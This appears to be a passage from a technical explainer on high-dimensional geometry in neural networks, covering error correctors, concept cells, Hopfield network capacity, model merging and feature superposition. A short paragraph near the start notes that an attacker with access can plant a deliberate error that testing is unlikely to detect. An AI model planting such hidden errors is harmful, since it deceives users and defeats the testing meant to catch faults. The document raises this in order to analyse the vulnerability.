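Grechuk and colleagues acknowledge that a system becomes less flexible as it gains correctors. They propose periodically building the corrections into the system. The corrected system labels randomly generated examples, and a copy without correctors learns from these labels. This still requires retraining, although one round could incorporate many corrections.

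The same geometry also helps attackers. If a small addition can change a system's answer to one input without changing its other answers, someone with access to the system can add a deliberate error that ordinary testing is very unlikely to reveal. Grechuk and colleagues therefore regard analyzing such vulnerabilities as a second application of the theorems.

### Recognising the next error

A corrector that fires only on the stored error is of little use, because the system will seldom meet exactly the same input again. The theorems guarantee that the corrector will not fire on other points from the sample, but not that it will fire on the next error of the same kind.

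Lowering the threshold α lets a corrector catch more errors similar to the stored one, but reduces the number of points from which it can reliably separate that error. For vectors of length one, a corrector with α = 0.9 accepts inputs within 26° of the stored error, and one with α = 0.5 accepts inputs within 60°. If two errors share a common part and each also has an unrelated part of the same length, their cosine is about 0.5. A corrector built for the first error with α = 0.9 will miss the second. Lowering α to just under 0.5 would catch it, but in 100 dimensions this reduces the number of points from which one error is reliably separable from about 10³⁵ to fewer than 190,000. In the pedestrian experiment, the threshold for a single error was the error's own score, so a similar false alarm with a slightly lower score would not have been corrected.

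Grechuk and colleagues argue that the number of examples needed to learn a new kind of input depends on how the system represents its inputs. One or a few are enough if all examples of that kind lie close together in the network's internal space, but otherwise learning may require exponentially many. On this view, a successful network has already built a compact representation, and the separation theorems explain why a simple rule is then enough to separate the new kind from other inputs.

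The face data partly support this. At α = 0.8, 4,003 photographs each produced a rule that accepted at least one other photograph of the same person and none of anyone else. But another 9,175 produced rules that accepted no other photograph, partly because many people appear in the dataset only once.

Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024), in *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, address new errors directly, and their theory does not depend on high dimension. Their corrector gives each of the system's answers a score and rejects the answer if the score is below a threshold. They choose the threshold so that it rejects a share Δ of n known errors. If future errors come from the same distribution and the scoring rule was fixed beforehand, the probability of rejecting a new error is at least

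(Δ − s)(1 − 2·exp(−2ns²))

for any s between 0 and Δ. Here s allows for the difference between the known errors and errors in general, and the exponential limits the probability of a larger difference. With 1,562 known errors and Δ = 0.96, the best choice of s guarantees that the corrector rejects about 91 percent of new errors. With 45 known errors and Δ = 0.78, the guarantee is only 54 percent. The method thus replaces learning from a single error with learning from dozens or hundreds.

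Tyukin and colleagues tested the corrector on a network that sorts photographs of broken Roman pottery into five vessel shapes, a hard task with little training data. The corrector used 14 directions from a 512-dimensional layer. On new photographs, the share of errors it failed to reject ranged from 4 percent for one shape to 73 percent for another. For two shapes, the share exceeded the theoretical maximum, which they attribute to having few test errors for those shapes (12 and 15). They had also fitted the scoring rule to the same photographs as the threshold, which the theorem does not allow.

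Over all five shapes, the corrector rejected about 90 percent of the network's errors, but also about 70 percent of the network's correct answers. Accuracy was about 69 percent on the answers it kept, compared with about 42 percent on all answers. This is useful if an expert can examine the rejected cases, as the authors suggest, but the corrector is far from preserving the network's correct behaviour.

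### Neurons that respond to one person

Some neurons in the human brain respond to one particular person or object and to almost nothing else the experimenters show. A famous example responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Neuroscientists call such neurons concept cells or grandmother cells. The second name comes from a story Jerome Lettvin told around 1969, in which a surgeon erases a concept from a patient's memory by removing the corresponding cells.

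*The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2018) argues that high dimension makes this selectivity easy to achieve. In a simple model, a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold, so it is a linear classifier. If many neurons receive the same high-dimensional signal, each can single out a different stimulus, and there can be many more such neurons than dimensions. The paper also uses the model to explain how a neuron can respond to several unrelated stimuli and learn a new one by associating it with a stimulus it already recognises.

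The separation theorems explain only part of what concept cells do. Gorban and colleagues list invariance as a second property of these cells, meaning they respond to different pictures of a person, the person's name and even the thought of them. A rule that separates one picture from all others lacks this property. As with correctors, earlier processing has to bring the different forms of a concept close together before one neuron can recognise them all.

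Experiments also only partly support the idea of one cell per concept. In some experiments, the Jennifer Aniston neuron did not respond to pictures that showed her with Brad Pitt. Neurons can also respond to two concepts that often appear together, and such an association can form after a single exposure. Gorban and colleagues therefore treat the pure grandmother cell as an idealisation, and note that researchers now think a small group of neurons represents each concept.

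The journal *Physics of Life Reviews* published commentaries on the article in 2019. Vladik Kreinovich described the phenomena as "unheard-of simplicity", a phrase from the poet Boris Pasternak. Věra Kůrková wrote about the geometry of high-dimensional spheres, and Grechuk and colleagues cite her commentary for the point that it is important to move beyond assuming that data points are independent and identically distributed. Moving beyond that assumption also matters for the brain, because the things a person sees are neither independent nor evenly spread. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, who led the Jennifer Aniston experiments, returned to Lettvin's story in a commentary that Grechuk and colleagues cite to support the link between separation theorems and concept cells.

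## Storing many labels in shared weights

Each corrector in the previous section had its own weights, but a single classifier that learns many examples stores all their labels in the same d weights. How many labels these weights can hold depends on the cosines between the examples and on the learning rule.

### Labels stored by addition

The simplest learning rule is the one from the first section, which adds inputs labelled yes (+1) and subtracts inputs labelled no (−1). For P inputs x₁, …, x_P of length one with labels y₁, …, y_P, the weights become

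w = y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y_P x_P.

The inner product of w with the first input is

⟨w, x₁⟩ = y₁ + y₂⟨x₂, x₁⟩ + … + y_P⟨x_P, x₁⟩.

The first term is the correct label, and the others are crosstalk from the other stored items. If the inputs point in random directions, each crosstalk term is typically 1/√d in size with a random sign, so their sum is about √(P/d) in size. This is the formula for crosstalk among active features, with P in place of k.

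The classifier gets a label wrong when the crosstalk has the opposite sign and is larger than 1. In 1,000 dimensions, treating the crosstalk as normally distributed gives these error rates:

| Stored labels P | Typical crosstalk, √(P/d) | Error rate | Expected number of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.27 | 0.013% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.08% | 0.08 |
| 140 | 0.37 | 0.4% | 0.5 |
| 500 | 0.71 | 8% | 39 |
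| 1,000 | 1.00 | 16% | 159 |

With 75 labels, there is a 99 percent probability that all of them are right.

It is harder to test whether a vector belongs to a stored set, a problem that Andrecut (2018), in *High-Dimensional Vector Semantics*, solves with a plain sum of the set's members. The reading averages 1 for members and 0 for other vectors, so a threshold of 1/2 leaves only half as much room for crosstalk. With 140 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the test errs on about 9 percent of members and 9 percent of non-members. (Andrecut puts the size of the set at 375 for this error rate, but that figure confuses the standard deviation with the variance.)

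The crosstalk is worse when inputs vary more in some directions than in others. The 768-dimensional example in the section on random directions had an effective dimension of only 133. Storing 100 labels in that example gives an error rate of about 12 percent, compared with 0.3 percent if all 768 dimensions had equal variance.

A shared mean can be even more harmful, because its contributions do not cancel. Suppose every pair of inputs has a cosine similarity of 0.2 and 60 of 100 labels are yes. The readings are then 4.8 for every yes and 3.2 for every no, so a threshold of zero misclassifies all 40 inputs labeled no. Moving the threshold to 4 fixes this, as does subtracting the mean from the inputs before storing them.

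### More classifiers over the same inputs

Suppose 1,000 classifiers learn different labels for the same 100 inputs in 1,000 dimensions. Each classifier stores its 100 labels in its own weight vector, so its error rate is 0.08 percent, the same as it would be alone. Each additional classifier adds 1,000 weights and leaves the existing ones unchanged. The total number of errors grows to about 78 among the 100,000 labels, but only because there are more labels.

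The result is different if several classifiers share one weight vector. One way to do this is to give each classifier a key, a fixed random pattern of +1s and −1s, and multiply every input by the key, entry by entry, before storing or reading it. The same photograph then has nearly perpendicular vectors for different classifiers. But all the labels are still added into one sum, so the crosstalk depends on the total number of labels, however they are divided among classifiers. Ten classifiers with 100 labels each produce crosstalk of about 1 and an error rate of 16 percent.

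Neural networks often compute the classifiers' inputs in earlier layers. If training a new classifier also changes those layers, it changes the inputs of all the old classifiers and can make them less accurate.

### What a training step does to other inputs

Most networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For a linear unit with output ⟨w, x⟩, target y and squared error, one step with learning rate η is

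w ← w + η(y − ⟨w, x⟩)x.

The step adds a multiple of x to the weights, so it changes the output for any other input x′ by η(y − ⟨w, x⟩)⟨x, x′⟩. If the inputs have length one and η is 1, the step fully corrects the output for x and changes the output for x′ by that correction times the cosine of the angle between x and x′.

In 1,000 dimensions this cosine is typically about 0.03, so correcting an error of 1 on one input moves the output for an unrelated input by about 0.03. After 100 such corrections on unrelated inputs, the output has typically moved by about 0.3, and after 1,000 by about 1, which is enough to flip a label. If each pair of inputs has a cosine of 0.2 and all the corrections have the same sign, 100 corrections can move the output by 20.

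In a deep network, the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights takes the place of the input vector. A small training step on one example changes the output for another in proportion to the inner product of their gradients.

### Rules that cancel the crosstalk

Addition gives every example the same weight, whatever the other examples are. Suppose three unit vectors have pairwise cosines of 0.8 and the labels yes (+1), no (−1) and no (−1). If we multiply each vector by its label and add the results, the reading for the first vector is 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6, which wrongly labels it no. Multiplying the vectors by about 6.5, −3.5 and −3.5 instead gives readings of exactly 1, −1 and −1.

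Least squares finds such coefficients by solving a system of linear equations, one for each stored label. It can reproduce every label exactly if the inputs are linearly independent, which random inputs practically always are when P is at most d. Gradient descent also reaches this solution if it starts from zero weights and makes enough passes through the examples with small steps.

The drawback is greater sensitivity to noise. Only the part of each input that lies outside the span of the others distinguishes it from them, and this part shrinks as P approaches d. For random inputs of length one, the margin of the least-squares solution is about √(1/P − 1/d). In 1,000 dimensions, this is 0.095 for 100 labels and 0.011 for 900.

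The perceptron rule, from Frank Rosenblatt's work in the 1950s and 1960s, adds or subtracts an input only when the classifier currently gets its label wrong. It stops after a limited number of corrections if any linear classifier with threshold zero can produce the labels:

1. Suppose a unit vector u classifies every input of length one correctly with margin γ. Each correction then increases ⟨u, w⟩ by at least γ.
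2. A correction happens only when the old reading has the wrong sign or is zero, so it increases the squared length of w by at most 1.
3. After n corrections, ⟨u, w⟩ is at least nγ and the length of w is at most √n. Since ⟨u, w⟩ cannot exceed the length of w, n is at most 1/γ².

For 100 random labels in 1,000 dimensions, the least-squares margin of 0.095 limits the number of corrections to about 111. The perceptron rule also works with more than d labels, up to the limit of about 2d for random labels.

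| Rule, in 1,000 dimensions | Random labels it can store without error |
|---|---|
| Addition | about 75 |
| Least squares, all readings exactly ±1 | 1,000 |
| Perceptron rule | about 1,900 |

The last figure uses Cover's count, which shows that a linear classifier can produce 98.9 percent of the labellings of 1,900 points. Addition has the advantage of needing each example only once, while the other rules must revisit old examples or keep a summary of them.

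### Patterns in Hopfield networks

A Hopfield network, which John Hopfield introduced in 1982, stores patterns in the connections between d neurons, each in state +1 or −1. A pattern specifies the state of every neuron. The weight between two neurons is the product of their states, summed over all stored patterns. To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged version and repeatedly sets each neuron to the sign of its weighted input from the others.

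Each neuron is therefore a linear classifier that stores its labels by addition. Its inputs are the patterns, and its label for each pattern is its own state in that pattern. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) separates each neuron's input into signal and noise in this way. The noise is again about √(P/d) times the signal, so with 0.14d random patterns, about 0.4 percent of the neurons flip wrongly in the first step.

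How many patterns fit depends on how many errors are acceptable. Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity*, list the main results, which hold for random patterns and large d:

| Requirement | Capacity | For d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One given pattern is exactly stable | d/(2 ln d) | 72 |
| Every stored pattern is exactly stable | d/(4 ln d) | 36 |
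| A small fraction of wrong neurons is acceptable | 0.138d | 138 |

The first two follow from the tail bound for sums of random signs. A given neuron's output is wrong with probability at most exp(−d/(2P)). For one pattern to be stable, all d outputs must be correct, so d·exp(−d/(2P)) has to be small, which requires P to be below d/(2 ln d). For all P patterns to be stable, about P·d outputs must be correct, so ln(P·d) replaces ln d in this limit. Since ln P is close to ln d, the logarithm roughly doubles and the capacity halves to about d/(4 ln d).

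The third limit accounts for the errors that wrong neurons feed into the next step. Below 0.138d patterns the errors stay few, but above that the network can recall almost none of its patterns, as *Dynamic Capacity Estimation in Hopfield Networks* (2017) describes. If the network starts from patterns with a fraction δ of the entries flipped, the signal is multiplied by 1 − 2δ, and the limit for recalling every pattern becomes (1 − 2δ)²·d/(4 ln d). For 1,000 neurons, flipping a tenth of the entries lowers this limit from 36 to 23 patterns.

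Patterns with unequal numbers of +1s and −1s behave like inputs with a shared mean. According to *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024), the standard rule can store only a constant number of such patterns, however many neurons there are. If three quarters of the entries are +1, for instance, each stored pattern pushes every neuron towards +1 by an average of 0.125 times the signal, so after about eight patterns the total push outweighs the signal for any −1. The pseudo-inverse rule, which applies least squares to every neuron, raises the capacity to d patterns and also works for correlated patterns.

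Dense associative memories store far more patterns than ordinary Hopfield networks. They compute the overlap between the current state and each stored pattern, then apply a steep function to each overlap before adding them up, which suppresses the many small overlaps. Krotov and colleagues derive a capacity proportional to dⁿ⁻¹ when this function is the n-th power in the network's energy, where n = 2 gives the ordinary Hopfield network. With an exponential function, Demircigil and colleagues prove that the capacity grows exponentially with d, even if the network has to correct a fixed fraction of flipped entries.

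These networks also need more storage. For n = 3 they have a weight for every set of three neurons instead of every pair. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, the formula by Krotov and colleagues gives about 0.3 stored pattern entries per weight for both n = 2 and n = 3. The exponential version has to keep the patterns themselves, so its storage grows with every pattern. Its capacity therefore does not show that exponentially many patterns can share a fixed set of weights.

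### Sums of random symbols

Hyperdimensional computing stores a set of symbols as the sum of their random vectors, and the number of dimensions needed to look up one symbol grows as k log m. Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, extend this to comparing two sets. The inner product of two sums estimates how many symbols the sets share, with an error of about √(N/d), where N is the product of the two set sizes. To get the exact number for M pairs of sets by rounding, with failure probability δ, it is enough to have

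d of order N·log(M/δ),

where N is now the largest such product. Looking up one symbol is the case in which one set has a single member, so N equals k.

Comparing two sets is much harder than checking whether a set contains one symbol. In 10,000 dimensions, with sets of 20 symbols, the crosstalk is about 0.04 for the check and 0.2 for the comparison. Rounding the result of the comparison to the nearest whole number gives the wrong answer about 1 percent of the time.

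Some systems save memory by rounding every entry of the sum to +1 or −1. For large sets, rounding requires about 1.6 times as many dimensions to look up symbols with the same reliability. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) finds that theory predicts the accuracy of such memories very closely, and reports that later methods store up to 1.4 bits per entry.

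Hyperdimensional computing also uses keys, multiplying a random sign vector that serves as the key by another that serves as the value, entry by entry. The product is nearly perpendicular to both, and multiplying it by the key again restores the value. A sum of these products can therefore store many key-value pairs, and multiplying the sum by one key gives that key's value plus crosstalk from the other pairs.

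### Whole models in one sum

The same method can store entire neural networks. *Superposition of many models into one* (2019) transforms each network's weights differently, adds the results, and recovers a network by reversing its transformation.

*RanDeS* (Zhou, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) does this for fine-tuned models, which are copies of one base model trained further for different tasks. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the base model's. Before adding the task vectors together, the method shuffles each one's layers and flips the signs of random columns. To run a task, it reverses the changes made to that task's vector, which restores that vector and leaves the others scrambled.

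They tested this on versions of the image model CLIP, each fine-tuned for a different classification task. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Number of models | Plain addition | With random shuffling and sign flips | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 84.0 | 94.3 | 94.4 |
| 14 | 79.1 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| 20 | 73.8 | 93.5 | 94.2 |

The combined 20 models took up 2.87 gigabytes, compared with 25.84 for separate ones.

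This is strong evidence that random, nearly perpendicular weight changes interfere less than the original task vectors do. They probably interfere less because, as in a linear unit, the wanted weights line up with the task's inputs, while the scrambled weights have only small, random inner products with those inputs. The unwanted part of the sum is still large. If 20 task vectors are equally long and exactly perpendicular, the 19 unwanted ones add up to a vector 4.4 times as long as the wanted one.

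Using the method requires knowing which task each input belongs to, because the task determines which transformation to apply. Ordinary model merging has no keys and uses one set of weights for every task.

### Merging without keys

Many merging methods try to make task vectors closer to perpendicular. They often work with LoRA adapters, which store a fine-tuned weight change as the product of two thin matrices. *LoRI* (2025) freezes one of the two matrices at random values so that different adapters are almost perpendicular, and reports less interference after merging. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) found that the average accuracy of merged adapters dropped significantly when the adapters were less orthogonal. *Model Merging* (2026) reports consistent gains from making the main directions of different tasks' weight changes perpendicular.

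In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about image generation. They trained 30 adapters, each for one object or animal, and merged every pair in three ways. Plain addition summed the adapters' outputs. The orthogonal method let each adapter change only a separate random half of the output entries, which made their contributions exactly perpendicular. A control dropped half of each adapter's entries at random but allowed overlaps.

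Each method produced 1,740 images, and five people judged which of two images better represented both concepts. They preferred the orthogonal method to the control in 52.7 percent of cases, but preferred plain addition to the orthogonal method in 81.3 percent. Dropping entries lowered image quality, so only the comparison with the control isolates the benefit of orthogonality, which was slight. Adapters trained separately on different concepts may already be nearly orthogonal, which would leave the method little to improve.

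McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained one copy of the language model Qwen3-8B on easier tasks and another on harder tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model operates simulated apps. The two copies' task vectors had a cosine of 0.06 to 0.10, compared with less than 0.0001 for random adapters and about 0.8 for two stages of the same training run. McClendon merged the copies using two standard methods, TIES and RAM+, and also trained one model on both sets of tasks.

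| Model | Average partial score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on easier tasks | 0.379 | 12.5% |
| Trained on harder tasks | 0.523 | 13.7% |
| Merged with RAM+ | 0.459 | 15.5% |
| Merged with TIES | 0.446 | 14.3% |
| Trained on both | 0.539 | 16.1% |

The differences in completed tasks are too small to be significant with 168 test tasks. On the partial score, both merged models did significantly worse than the jointly trained one. Near-orthogonality did not prevent this loss, probably because both methods came close to averaging the task vectors. Averaging two perpendicular vectors leaves each at half strength, even without crosstalk. The result may not hold more widely, because it comes from only one pair of models and one training run for each.

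Two adapters can have a small cosine even if they have learned the same thing. *Mostly Reading* (2026) compared 11,175 pairs of adapters trained on different documents and found an average cosine of 0.0066. Two adapters that receive exactly the same training signal would have an even smaller cosine, about 0.0018, if their random starting matrices differed and stayed close to their initial values.

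Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *Model Merging* notes that interference in merging has no established formal definition. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) measures it as the variance between the models' weight changes, which is zero for identical changes and large for perpendicular ones. By that measure, making task vectors perpendicular can increase interference. Measuring interference in the model's outputs may not help either, since *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) finds that such measurements do not track when merged models collapse.

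### Perpendicular to the old inputs

Whether a weight change alters a linear unit's reading of an input depends on the angle between the change and the input, not on the angle between that change and another weight change. For example, the weights (1, 0) give the input (1, 1) a reading of 1. Adding (0, −2) turns the reading into −1, even though this change is perpendicular to the weights. Adding (3, −3), which is at 45° to the weights, leaves the reading at 1 because this change is perpendicular to the input.

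Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, turns this into a formula for catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an old skill when a network learns a new one. Suppose a linear unit has learned task A as well as possible, and learning task B then changes its weights by Δ. With squared error and fixed inputs, the loss on task A rises by exactly

½·ΔᵀΣΔ,

where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over task A's inputs x. This is half the average squared change in the outputs for task A. It is zero only if Δ is perpendicular to every input that occurs in task A.

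Σ also determines the best way to merge two linear units that have learned tasks A and B. If their weights are w_A and w_B, the merged weights with the lowest total loss are

(Σ_A + Σ_B)⁻¹(Σ_A w_A + Σ_B w_B)

when the inverse exists. This is the least-squares solution for both tasks' data together, so it cancels as much crosstalk as one set of weights can. Störk tested it on images of digits in five rotations, with a separate task for each rotation. The merged classifier reached an accuracy of 0.885, compared with 0.903 for separate ones. Its remaining loss was 0.032, while a merge that ignored the inputs' distribution had a loss of 0.38.

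When a network learns tasks one after another, methods such as orthogonal gradient descent and gradient projection memory record the directions that earlier tasks used and remove the part of each new update that lies along them. In Störk's experiments with linear units, this kept the old task's loss below 10⁻¹⁷ but could not resolve a conflict between tasks. In one case, ordinary training raised the loss on the old task by 13.94, while projection prevented any increase but left the same loss of 13.94 on the new task.

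Projection can also block useful learning, because two tasks that need similar answers benefit from sharing directions. In a test with limited data, sharing directions worked better than separating them once the similarity between the tasks' targets exceeded about 0.26. Störk's own method therefore projects updates only when tasks conflict.

Exact protection is possible only while unused directions remain. If each task's inputs span r new dimensions, d/r tasks use up all d dimensions. With 24 dimensions and two new ones per task, errors appeared, as predicted, once there were more than 12 tasks.

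Allowing nearly perpendicular updates does not raise this limit much. Suppose each task uses a random 10-dimensional subspace of a 1,000-dimensional space, and learning it changes the weights by a vector of fixed length within that subspace. On average, 1 percent of the squared length of each change lies in any one earlier task's subspace. After 100 further tasks, which is also the number of tasks that exact projection can protect, the accumulated change in that subspace is about as long as the change that stored the earlier task.

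## How directions are arranged in trained networks

Most of the estimates so far assume random directions. Training optimizes directions, so they could interfere with one another more or less than random ones do. In the large models that researchers have measured, learned directions overlap somewhat more than random ones, partly because related features point in similar directions.

### Polygons in small networks

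In 2022 Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress a list of feature strengths and then restore it. Such a network multiplies each of m strengths by a representation vector and adds the results into a state x of d dimensions. It then reads each feature with the same vector aᵢ, followed by a bias cᵢ and a ReLU:

output i = ReLU(⟨aᵢ, x⟩ + cᵢ).

Training adjusts the vectors and biases to reduce the squared error, with more weight on features that the experimenters marked as important.

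How the network stored five features in two dimensions depended on how often the features were absent. When all five were always active, the network stored the two most important ones along perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90 percent, it stored all five as vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

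In a pentagon of unit vectors, each vector has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. If one feature is active at strength 1, its own reading is 1, its neighbours' readings are 0.31, and the ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. A bias of −0.31 brings the neighbours' readings to zero too, but lowers the correct reading to 0.69. Shi and colleagues describe this as a general tradeoff in these networks, which suppress small interference but also shrink the true values. Making all the vectors 1.2 times as long, and scaling the bias to match, restores the reading to 1 at full strength, but the reading for a feature at half strength is then only 0.28.

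A feature's capacity measures how much of the space it takes up. For unit vectors, capacity is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared cosines with all the features, including itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. Each member of an opposite pair has 1/2, and each corner of the pentagon has 2/5, so the pentagon's five features together take up two dimensions.

The densest regular arrangement in these experiments held eight features in three dimensions, at the corners of a square antiprism (two parallel squares, one turned by 45 degrees). Larger toy networks divided their features into groups. Each group formed a small polygon or polyhedron in its own subspace, and the subspaces were perpendicular to each other. This resembles the three-block construction in 768 dimensions, where vectors in different blocks do not interfere. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us,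 Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* relays a better-informed friend's warning not to expect recognisable pentagons in a model such as GPT-4. The toy features were also statistically independent, unlike those of language.

### Overlap and the size of a model

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used the same kind of toy network to study why larger language models make smaller errors. They controlled how many features the network packed into its dimensions by changing how strongly training penalised or encouraged large weights.

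When the network stored few features in superposition, its loss fell as a power of the width d only if the feature frequencies also followed a power law. When it stored many, the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/d for a wide range of frequency distributions. The typical squared crosstalk between nearly perpendicular vectors is also proportional to 1/d, so doubling the width halves it. Liu and colleagues found that vectors in open language models overlap in this way too, and that the models' losses fall with width at about the predicted rate.

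This plausibly explains part of the loss, but the agreement is weak evidence about how the directions are arranged, because random directions give the same 1/d, and so do the most evenly spread ones when features far outnumber dimensions.

### Word vectors with a shared direction

A language model first replaces each token (a word or piece of a word) with a learned vector called its input embedding. Luisto computed the cosines between these vectors in 13 models from 2018 and 2019. The table shows the results for six of these models and the typical cosine between random directions.

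| Model | Dimensions | Mean cosine | Standard deviation | Random directions, 1/√d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (base) | 768 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.036 |
| T5 (small) | 512 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.044 |
| GPT-2 (small) | 768 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.036 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 1,024 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.031 |
| BERT (base, uncased) | 768 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.036 |
| DistilBERT (uncased) | 768 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.036 |

The average cosine was positive in all 13 models, and strongly negative cosines were rare. The two sizes of RoBERTa had very different averages, so a model's language and general design do not determine its average.

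A positive average cosine is harmful when vectors are added, because crosstalk accumulates instead of canceling. Suppose a network sums 20 unit vectors whose pairwise cosines are all about 0.27, as in GPT-2. The probe for a twenty-first vector that is not in the sum reads about 20 × 0.27 = 5.4. With random directions in 768 dimensions, it would typically read 0.16.

No single threshold can correct for the shift, because the shift depends on how many vectors are active. A threshold raised to suit 20 active vectors would be too high for ten, where the shift is only 2.7. Removing the shared direction from the probe works better. Each vector can be written as μ + uᵢ, where μ is the mean of all the vectors and uᵢ is perpendicular to μ. The squared length of μ is about 0.27 and that of uᵢ about 0.73. With uᵢ as the probe, the signal is 0.73 and μ contributes nothing, however many vectors are active.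 This uses up one of the 768 dimensions.

After centring, the cosines between GPT-2's embeddings would average about zero and have a standard deviation of at most about 0.07, twice the value for random vectors. This corresponds to an effective dimension of roughly 180 or more. Most of the apparent departure from near-orthogonality therefore comes from one shared direction, and the rest is modest.

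The embeddings are distinct from feature directions. Luisto suggests that most of them are combinations of more basic directions, in which case two embeddings have a large cosine because their tokens share features. There is also no reason for all the token vectors to be perpendicular, since they have to represent similarities as well as differences between tokens.

### What a change of coordinates does to a cosine

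The cosine between two vectors depends on the coordinates a network uses to represent them. Suppose a layer produces a state x and the next step computes Wx. Replacing x with Dx and W with WD⁻¹, for any invertible matrix D, leaves the result unchanged. But D can change the angles between vectors by stretching some directions more than others.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tried this on the last hidden layer of two small image classifiers. In a network that recognises digits, the change of coordinates left every prediction the same but moved the cosines between states by 0.13 on average. In a network for colour photographs they moved by 0.05. In both, about 1.6 of each image's ten nearest neighbours changed. (Cain puts this at 28 percent for the digits, but that is the drop in the Jaccard overlap, which divides the shared neighbours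 by all the distinct ones.)

Whitening is one way to fix the coordinates, since cosines in whitened coordinates no longer depend on how stretched the original space was.

Crosstalk does not have this ambiguity, because every inner product between a probe and a representation vector stays the same when D transforms the representation vectors and its inverse transforms the probes. Two features can therefore be perpendicular in one set of coordinates but not in another, even though the network's readings of them are identical. Measurements of interference should use quantities that such a change of coordinates does not affect.

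### Estimating directions with sparse autoencoders

Researchers have to find the directions of a model's features before they can measure crosstalk between those features. They most often use a sparse autoencoder, which learns the directions from the model's internal states without labels.

For each state, a sparse autoencoder uses encoder vectors to compute a reading for each of m units, called latents, where m is usually many times the dimension d. It sets most readings to zero, for example by keeping only the k largest. It then rebuilds the state as a sum of decoder vectors, one per latent, weighted by the remaining readings. Training on many states adjusts the encoder and decoder vectors to bring the rebuilt state as close as possible to the original. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a latent most strongly and try to name what they have in common.

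The decoder vectors are estimates of the model's representation vectors, and good reconstruction alone does not show that they are accurate. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. An autoencoder may also split one feature of the model among several latents. Some latents never activate on real data, but their decoder vectors are still included in any measurement of the geometry.

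### Trained directions compared with random ones

Borobia and colleagues call hᵢ = ⟨aᵢ, S⁻¹aᵢ⟩, with S = Σ aⱼaⱼᵀ, the leverage of feature i. It is small if the other vectors cover the direction of aᵢ well. Even the best probe for feature i, with a gain of 1, picks up a total squared crosstalk of 1/hᵢ − 1 from the other features.

For the "cat", "happy" and "French" vectors (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), S is a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, and the leverages are 0.5, 0.82 and 0.68. "Cat" lies between the other two and has the most unavoidable squared crosstalk, at 1, compared with 0.22 for "happy" and 0.47 for "French". The total is 1.69. Three vectors at 120° to each other would have a total of 1.5, the Welch minimum for three vectors in a plane.

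Dividing the unavoidable crosstalk by the Welch minimum gives the ratio

R = (d/(m(m − d)))·(Σ 1/hᵢ − m),

which is 1.13 for the example. R equals 1 exactly when every feature has the same leverage, and otherwise exceeds 1. An invertible change of coordinates leaves R unchanged, but changing the lengths of individual vectors does not, so Borobia and colleagues scaled every vector to length one in the released models' matrices.

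They computed R for 40 matrices from five model families, with 576 to 4,096 dimensions and 4.5 to 85 times as many vectors as dimensions. Twenty-four are decoders of sparse autoencoders. The other 16 come from the language model LFM2.5-350M itself and contain the vectors that its neurons add to the model's state. (The paper's introduction calls all 40 autoencoders, but its abstract and its description of the data separate the two kinds.)

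| Set of vectors | Ratio R |
|---|---|
| Random vectors, seven sets of matching shapes | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| The 40 released matrices | 1.0055 to 1.2018 |
| Autoencoders for a randomly initialised SmolLM2-135M, ten layers | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |

All 40 had more unavoidable crosstalk than random vectors of the same shape. The last row of the table compares two sets of autoencoders that EleutherAI, a research group, trained in the same way, one on the language model SmolLM2-135M and one on a copy with random weights. The autoencoders for the random copy had R close to 1, while those for the trained model had a higher R in each of the ten layers. The unevenness therefore comes mostly from what the model learned, and only slightly from how autoencoders are fitted. This control exists for only one small model.

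R varied much more with the layer than with the number of latents. In Qwen3-8B, R was 1.20 at layer 17 and 1.02 at the last layer. In a single layer of Pythia-160m, R stayed between 1.067 and 1.075 as the number of latents rose from 5 to 85 times the dimension.

R compares squared crosstalk, so even its largest value, 1.20, means that typical crosstalk is only about 10 percent above the minimum. The formulas for random directions are therefore a good guide to the average interference among these trained directions under the best probes.

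Random vectors are less accurate predictors for the most crowded features. From the leverages, Borobia and colleagues calculated a number of active features at which at least one combination is certain to make some feature unreadable by any linear classifier. This number was between 13 and 45 for the released matrices, 4 to 40 lower than for random vectors of the same shape. Neither result shows how often such combinations occur in real text, or how much they would affect a researcher using the autoencoder.

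### Why a near-minimum is no achievement

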